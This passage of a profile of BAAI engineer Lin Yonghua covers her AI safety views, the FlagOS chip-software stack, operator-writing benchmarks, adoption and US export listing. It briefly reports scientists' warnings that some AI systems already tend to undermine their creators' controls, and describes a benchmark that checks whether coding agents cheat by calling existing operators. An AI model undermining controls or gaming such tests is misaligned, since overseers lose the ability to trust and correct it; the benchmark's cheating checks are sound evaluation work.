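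Lin argued that Chinese sites were more reliable because they must register with the state. Registration makes it easier to hold a site's owner responsible, but it does not ensure that the text is true or free of abuse, and Chinese content rules also exclude some accurate material. A model trained on few examples of fraud or abuse may also be worse at recognising them. BAAI also put its models through instruction tuning and red-team testing, so it did not rely on clean text alone.

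It is unclear whether Lin still thinks that models need no brake. Three of BAAI's leaders have publicly taken a stricter position through the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In March 2024 Zhang HongJiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan signed a statement in Beijing that called for a ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself without human help, seek power or deceive its creators. The ban would restrict what developers build as well as how people use it. Lin did not sign the statement, but the organisers may never have asked her to.

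Her 2023 description of Chinese models is out of date. In August 2025 the University of Hong Kong's business school tested 36 Chinese and American models on reasoning in Chinese. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro came first overall, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5, according to HKU's *港大經管學院發佈中文語境下AI「最強大腦」評測* (2025). Testing in Chinese may have helped the Chinese models. *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告* (蒋, 鲁 and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models that interpret images and also placed several Chinese models among the world's leaders, although foreign models were better at logical reasoning. It found that high performance and high safety did not always go together.

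In July 2025, scientists at the Shanghai meeting of the Dialogues warned that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls. In April 2026, scientists at the London meeting warned that attackers with limited skills could have some state-level hacking methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

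MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a 2026 speech in which China's president, Xi Jinping, called for countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute, compiled the document's quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are not a balanced sample of Chinese policy. In the same speech, Xi called for laws against abuse and malicious use, which is close to what Lin wanted in 2023. He also proposed monitoring and emergency response systems, which go beyond what Lin wanted.

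## FlagOS and the groups Lin leads today

Lin oversees BAAI's large-model research centre, AI systems research, open-source projects and work with industry, according to her PyTorch Day China biography. Neither that page nor HKU ICB's lists her team leaders or the size of her teams. Chinese press reports in October 2026 still called her chief engineer, so "CTO" on the HKU ICB page is probably a loose translation rather than a second post.

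A few people are publicly named for their work on particular projects. Zhu Qigang (朱其罡) leads a training programme for university teachers, and Guang Liu co-wrote two papers with Lin in 2026 on using AI to write operators, the basic computing routines that make up a model's calculations. FlagOS, the software stack Lin started, also relies on people outside BAAI. She said in October 2026 that more than 100 organisations were helping to build it.

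### Dependence on CUDA

Developers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which provides ready-made commands for neural networks. Each command calls one or more operators, such as matrix multiplication. To run fast, an operator has to suit the chip's design, including how many calculations the chip can do at once and how much memory sits close to its processing units. Nvidia has spent years building CUDA, its platform for programming its chips, and most AI developers write for CUDA first. Operators written for CUDA don't run on Huawei's Ascend chips, for example, until somebody rewrites or translates them.

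Each new model therefore creates work for every other chip maker. Lin told the business news site 财经网 (2026), in *对话智源研究院副院长林咏华*, that leading model developers used to set up a separate team for each chip maker, sometimes with engineers stationed on site. Ten models and twenty chips could need 200 separate adaptations. FlagOS is meant to be a common layer that every model and chip connects to, which would reduce the 200 adaptations to thirty connections at best. The number can be higher because new models often need operators that the common layer doesn't have yet.

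At a forum in Shanghai in July 2026, Lin gave three reasons for a common layer, according to 环球网's *WAIC 2026｜全球机构共同推动人工智能开放计算“众智”合作，打造全球 AI 普惠算力生态底座* (2026). A wider choice of hardware lowers prices, shared software makes it easier for new chip designs to compete, and hardware stays useful for longer. She stressed the last reason, saying that more than 80 percent of installed AI computing power is at least a year old, while developers tune new models for the newest chips. Companies write off their machines over five years, so a machine that can't run new models wastes most of the investment. Her wireless network cloud at IBM similarly aimed to change the software and keep the equipment.

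The *xLLM Technical Report* (2025) also describes AI software as too closely tied to particular hardware, and proposes its own common layer. If several such layers become popular, chip makers will have to support each of them, which will reduce the saving.

### The layers of FlagOS

The operator library, FlagGems, is written in Triton, a programming language for AI chips. In CUDA, a programmer specifies what each of thousands of parallel threads does. In Triton, the programmer describes a calculation on a whole block of numbers, and the compiler, the program that translates source code into a chip's instructions, divides the work among threads. Because the source code contains little detail about one chip's threads, a different compiler can translate it for a different chip. FlagGems plugs into PyTorch, so developers can keep their existing model code, and the compiler translates each operator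 when the program needs it. PyTorch (2025) announced in June 2025 that it had accepted FlagGems into its ecosystem of related projects, when the library had just over 180 operators.

According to FlagOS's documentation, BAAI built its compiler, FlagTree, from a copy of the original Triton compiler and is bringing the versions for different chips into one repository. The project has also extended the Triton language with Triton-TLE. Lin said Triton-TLE had outperformed the best open-source CUDA code on attention, the operator that relates each word in a text to the others.

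Large models need many chips that constantly exchange partial results. Each maker has its own software for this exchange. FlagCX, the communication library, uses that software where it exists and adds a common interface, which also lets chips from different makers work on the same job.

Plug-ins connect these layers to programs developers already use, such as vLLM for running models and Megatron-LM for training them. The plug-in for Nvidia's Transformer Engine can choose among the FlagOS, chip maker's and PyTorch versions of an operator, and it switches to another if the first choice fails. Lin said a chip maker needs one or two engineers for two to three weeks to connect to the main frameworks, after which the FlagOS community handles the updates.

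### Automatic operator writing

KernelGen writes new operators automatically. The user describes an operator in ordinary language, and the system looks up similar ones, writes Triton code, and tests it for accuracy and speed. It can then improve the code. The survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models suit this job because they have absorbed expert knowledge that is hard to write down as rules, and because they can use test results to work out what to fix.

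Lin's group has published some of the best evidence of how hard the job is. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), with Lin as last author, tested AI systems on writing 110 PyTorch operators in Triton for six hardware platforms: Nvidia, Moore Threads, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX and two left unnamed for commercial reasons. An operator had to pass every test to count as correct. The group also looked for cheating, since a system could pass by calling the existing operator instead of writing a new one. In one check, they replaced the new Triton code with an empty function and reran the program, because unchanged output would mean that the new code had done nothing.

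AutoKernel, an agent specialised in this work, got 87 percent of the operators right on Nvidia with one language model, but 25 percent on Iluvatar. Claude Code, a general coding agent, varied much less with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, getting 83 to 96 percent right across the six platforms. On one of the anonymous platforms, however, its correct operators ran at 0.18 times the speed of the existing ones, compared with 0.86 times on Nvidia. It also used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) on the other five platforms as it did on Nvidia.

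Some of the failures came from the chips' own software, which on Moore Threads repeatedly rejected code that mixed two sizes of integer. Triton code that is portable in principle can therefore still fail on a particular chip. Stronger language models released since then should raise the success rates, but the compilers still need to be repaired.

KernelGen was not among the systems in the benchmark's main results. It produced 765 operators in the quarter before the latest FlagOS release, according to the project's release text, 中华网's *智源众智FlagOS 2.2让前沿模型与多元算力协同演进* (2026). Of these, 416 were accurate on at least five Chinese chips and ran at least 80 percent as fast as the chips' native operators.

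### One model on a second chip

GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter language model from the Chinese company Zhipu, is an example of how the layers work together. After Zhipu released it openly, the FlagOS community prepared versions for four Chinese chips. FlagOS's page for the MetaX version gives the steps for one of these chips, the C550.

The engineers first put the software the model needs into a container, a package that runs the same way on any suitable machine. It holds compatible releases of vLLM and its plug-in, along with FlagGems, FlagTree, FlagCX and MetaX's version of PyTorch. Its label is dated 17 June 2026. A user downloads the container and the model's weights, edits the start-up scripts to match the local network, and runs one script on each of four machines. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take about 1.5 terabytes, so the model must be spread over many chips.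 Users then send the model questions exactly as they would to a vLLM server with Nvidia chips.

Moving a model to a different chip can change its answers slightly, because chips round numbers differently and operators add them in a different order. The engineers therefore compared GLM-5.2's scores on MetaX and Nvidia chips. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the model scored 84.34 percent on MetaX and 85.85 percent on Nvidia. The difference of three questions is small enough to be chance. A second test, of reasoning over long stories, was still running on MetaX when the page was published. The GPQA result is good evidence that the model still works after the move, but it doesn't measure how fast the model runs.

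### FlagOS 2.2

The community released FlagOS 2.2 on 30 September 2026 and presented it in Beijing on 17 October. It covers chips from 21 makers, up from 18 in June. The number of operators rose from 564 to 1,454, and they are spread over nine libraries.

The depth of support varies by chip. KernelGen works with nine chips, and a new debugging tool, FlagPrism, works with chips from five makers. The headline speed gain, about 27 percent, comes from tests of more than a thousand operators on ten chips, but the release text doesn't give a baseline for this figure. A whole model would gain less speed than its operators do. If the improved operators took up half of a model's running time, making them 27 percent faster would speed up the model by about 12 percent.

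The community says it has adapted new models to as many as 12 chips within a day of their release. According to the release text, users still need to test speed on their own workloads. Newer models may use number formats that older chips can't process. A new tool, FlagOS-Compressor, converts the weights and can also shrink them. It cut one Qwen model from 751 gigabytes to 382.

The gains were larger where the existing software was weaker. On Nvidia's H100, FlagOS made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash generate text 18 to 20 percent faster for each user. On T-Head's 810E, a Chinese chip, FlagOS was 83 to 92 percent faster than the chip's standard software.

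GLM-5.3-Flash running on Huawei's Ascend 910B is the best example for Lin's argument about old hardware. The model has 320 billion parameters but uses only 18 billion at a time, according to vLLM's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, which also describes a way to run it on Ascend chips without FlagOS. In a replay of work by AI agents, optimisation with FlagOS roughly doubled throughput, from 8,520 to 17,360 tokens a second.

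That figure counts the text the model reads as well as the text it writes, including input that the server has already processed and stored. Agents resend long histories at every step, so stored input can make up most of the total. The doubling still means the machines can handle more work, but they write fewer than 17,360 new tokens a second. In a separate test with an input of 512,000 tokens, the model wrote 60.9 tokens a second, about the same as an outside measurement of Zhipu's own online service.

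The project also estimated the cost, assuming that an eight-chip server rents for 16,500 yuan a month, that 93 percent of the input is already stored, and that the machines generating the output run at full capacity. With inputs of 256,000 tokens, a million tokens of output and the accompanying input would cost 59.27 yuan, compared with 73.55 yuan for the commercial service. With inputs twice as long, the costs would be 104.53 and 144.31 yuan.

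Full use is a lot to assume, and an idle server costs the same rent. The saving disappears if the machines run below about 81 percent of capacity in the first case, or about 72 percent in the second. Small and medium-sized computing centres in China use only 10 to 15 percent of their capacity, according to government figures that 环球网 cites. For a centre like that, the commercial service would be much cheaper unless FlagOS also brought in enough new work to keep the machines busy.

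### Is awareness the main obstacle?

Lin admitted in the October interview that the industry has no standard way to measure what FlagOS saves. She said it saves engineers' time, work on maintaining operator libraries, and computing. She added that no chip maker except Nvidia could easily maintain some 1,400 open-source operators on its own.

She was more confident about why adoption was slow. She thought the main obstacle was a lack of awareness, not the technology. Many Chinese developers were so used to CUDA that they didn't know a workable alternative existed, and only a small circle understood what FlagOS could do.

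Studies by other teams support part of this by showing that Triton can be fast on chips that Nvidia didn't make. *ML-Triton, A Multi-Level Compilation and Language Extension to Triton GPU Programming* (2025) reports that matrix multiplication in Triton on an Intel chip reached 94 to 96 percent of the speed of Intel's hand-tuned library. *Triton for MTIA* (2026), a study of Meta's custom AI chip, reports that similar operators matched expert-written code and exceeded 80 percent of the chip's theoretical limit.

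But each team first had to do a lot of work on its own chip, and the second team needed language extensions to get those results. Extensions for one chip make code harder to reuse on another.

Lin is probably right about companies that want to run a popular model on a well-supported chip. The technology mostly works for them, and they may not have heard of it. Her explanation is less convincing for anyone who needs unusual operators, top speed or one of the less mature chips. The results of Zang and colleagues, who are Lin's co-authors, are strong evidence that technology is still an obstacle for these users. A developer who knows FlagOS well could reasonably stay with CUDA because it causes less trouble.

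The evidence on adoption is thin. China Telecom has replaced some of the native operators in its Huawei-based training system with ones from FlagGems, and it used FlagOS to adapt one of its own models to ten chips. iSoftStone, an IT services company, cut the typical delay between tokens by 14.5 percent when it ran GLM-5.2 on four Ascend servers. Both companies are partners, and both cases come from the project's own release text. *一栈贯通，智算无界！2026人工智能开放计算大会暨众智FlagOS技术大会亮点速递* (中华网, 2026) lists Huawei Ascend, Li Auto and MiniMax as participants in the October conference, but attendance doesn't show that they use FlagOS.

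The project looks fairly small by its public figures. In November 2025, FlagOS's GitHub page showed 757 stars for FlagGems, a rough sign of developer interest. The MetaX version of GLM-5.2 had 130 downloads in a month on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. That figure undercounts its use because the instructions send users to ModelScope, a Chinese site. The project has grown since 2025, with 55 percent more code contributors, according to the release text.

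### Courses for university teachers

Lin wants FlagOS to spread abroad too. She told 财经网 that many foreign buyers were adding AMD or Qualcomm chips to their Nvidia ones to reduce risk, and were also assessing Chinese chips. She presents FlagOS as a neutral base for all these chips.

At the Shanghai forum on 19 July 2026, Mehdi Snene, a senior adviser to the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, proposed a working group to plan an international programme on open computing for developing regions. BAAI, Peking University, the Eclipse Foundation, a research council of the African Union and a study group of the International Telecommunication Union supported it. A year earlier, the envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said that Africa had less than 1 percent of the world's data centre capacity and fewer than 1,000 GPUs suitable for training AI models.

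The courses for teachers are further along than the working group. The first ran in Beijing from 15 to 30 April 2026. Of the 131 teachers from 24 African countries who applied, 11 completed it, and several then started courses on FlagOS in their own countries. The second ran from 12 to 25 October, with nearly 50 teachers from more than 30 countries, according to 中华网's *30多国高校教师齐聚 智源研究院众智FlagOS全球AI开放计算师资发展计划第二期开班* (2026). Just over 20 came from Africa and more than ten from Asia. BAAI organised it with the African Union's research council, Peking University and Renmin University, and the UN Development Programme supported it.

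Luo Guojie of Peking University and Wang Jing of Renmin University designed the main course. Teachers first do an experiment, such as writing a Triton operator or training a model across several chips, and then study the theory. Lin calls them "seed teachers" because each can go on to train many students. BAAI lets them keep using its online laboratory after they return home, which helps those whose universities have no AI chips but leaves their courses dependent on BAAI for computing power. The students learn on software that makes Chinese chips easier to adopt, so the teaching, while useful in itself, also helps build a market for those chips.

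### US export restrictions

The United States announced on 25 March 2025 that it was adding BAAI to its Entity List, along with about 80 others (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities*, 2025). Suppliers now need a licence to send BAAI any goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. A committee of government departments can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025).

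The notice accuses BAAI and a second organisation, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, of acquiring or trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation. It says they developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, without naming any or specifying what each organisation did. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* reported that BAAI called the decision wrong and "without any factual basis". BAAI also said that it publishes its research and takes part in international talks on AI safety, according to *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025). Publishing research doesn't rule out military use, since armies can also download open models. BAAI was still on the US list in February 2026, and on a similar Taiwanese one, according to OpenSanctions' *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*.

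The listing affects purchases more than open-source work. US export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download freely, and PyTorch accepted FlagGems three months after the decision. BAAI's researchers were still testing on Nvidia chips in 2026, though the listing makes it harder for the institute to buy new ones. This gives BAAI another reason to get good results from Chinese chips, but the listing can't have been the original reason, because Lin was already describing software for different makers' chips in June 2023.

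Cooperation may suffer indirectly, because foreign universities and companies often avoid listed organisations even where the law allows contact. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) warned that the decision would make it harder for countries to work together on AI risks.
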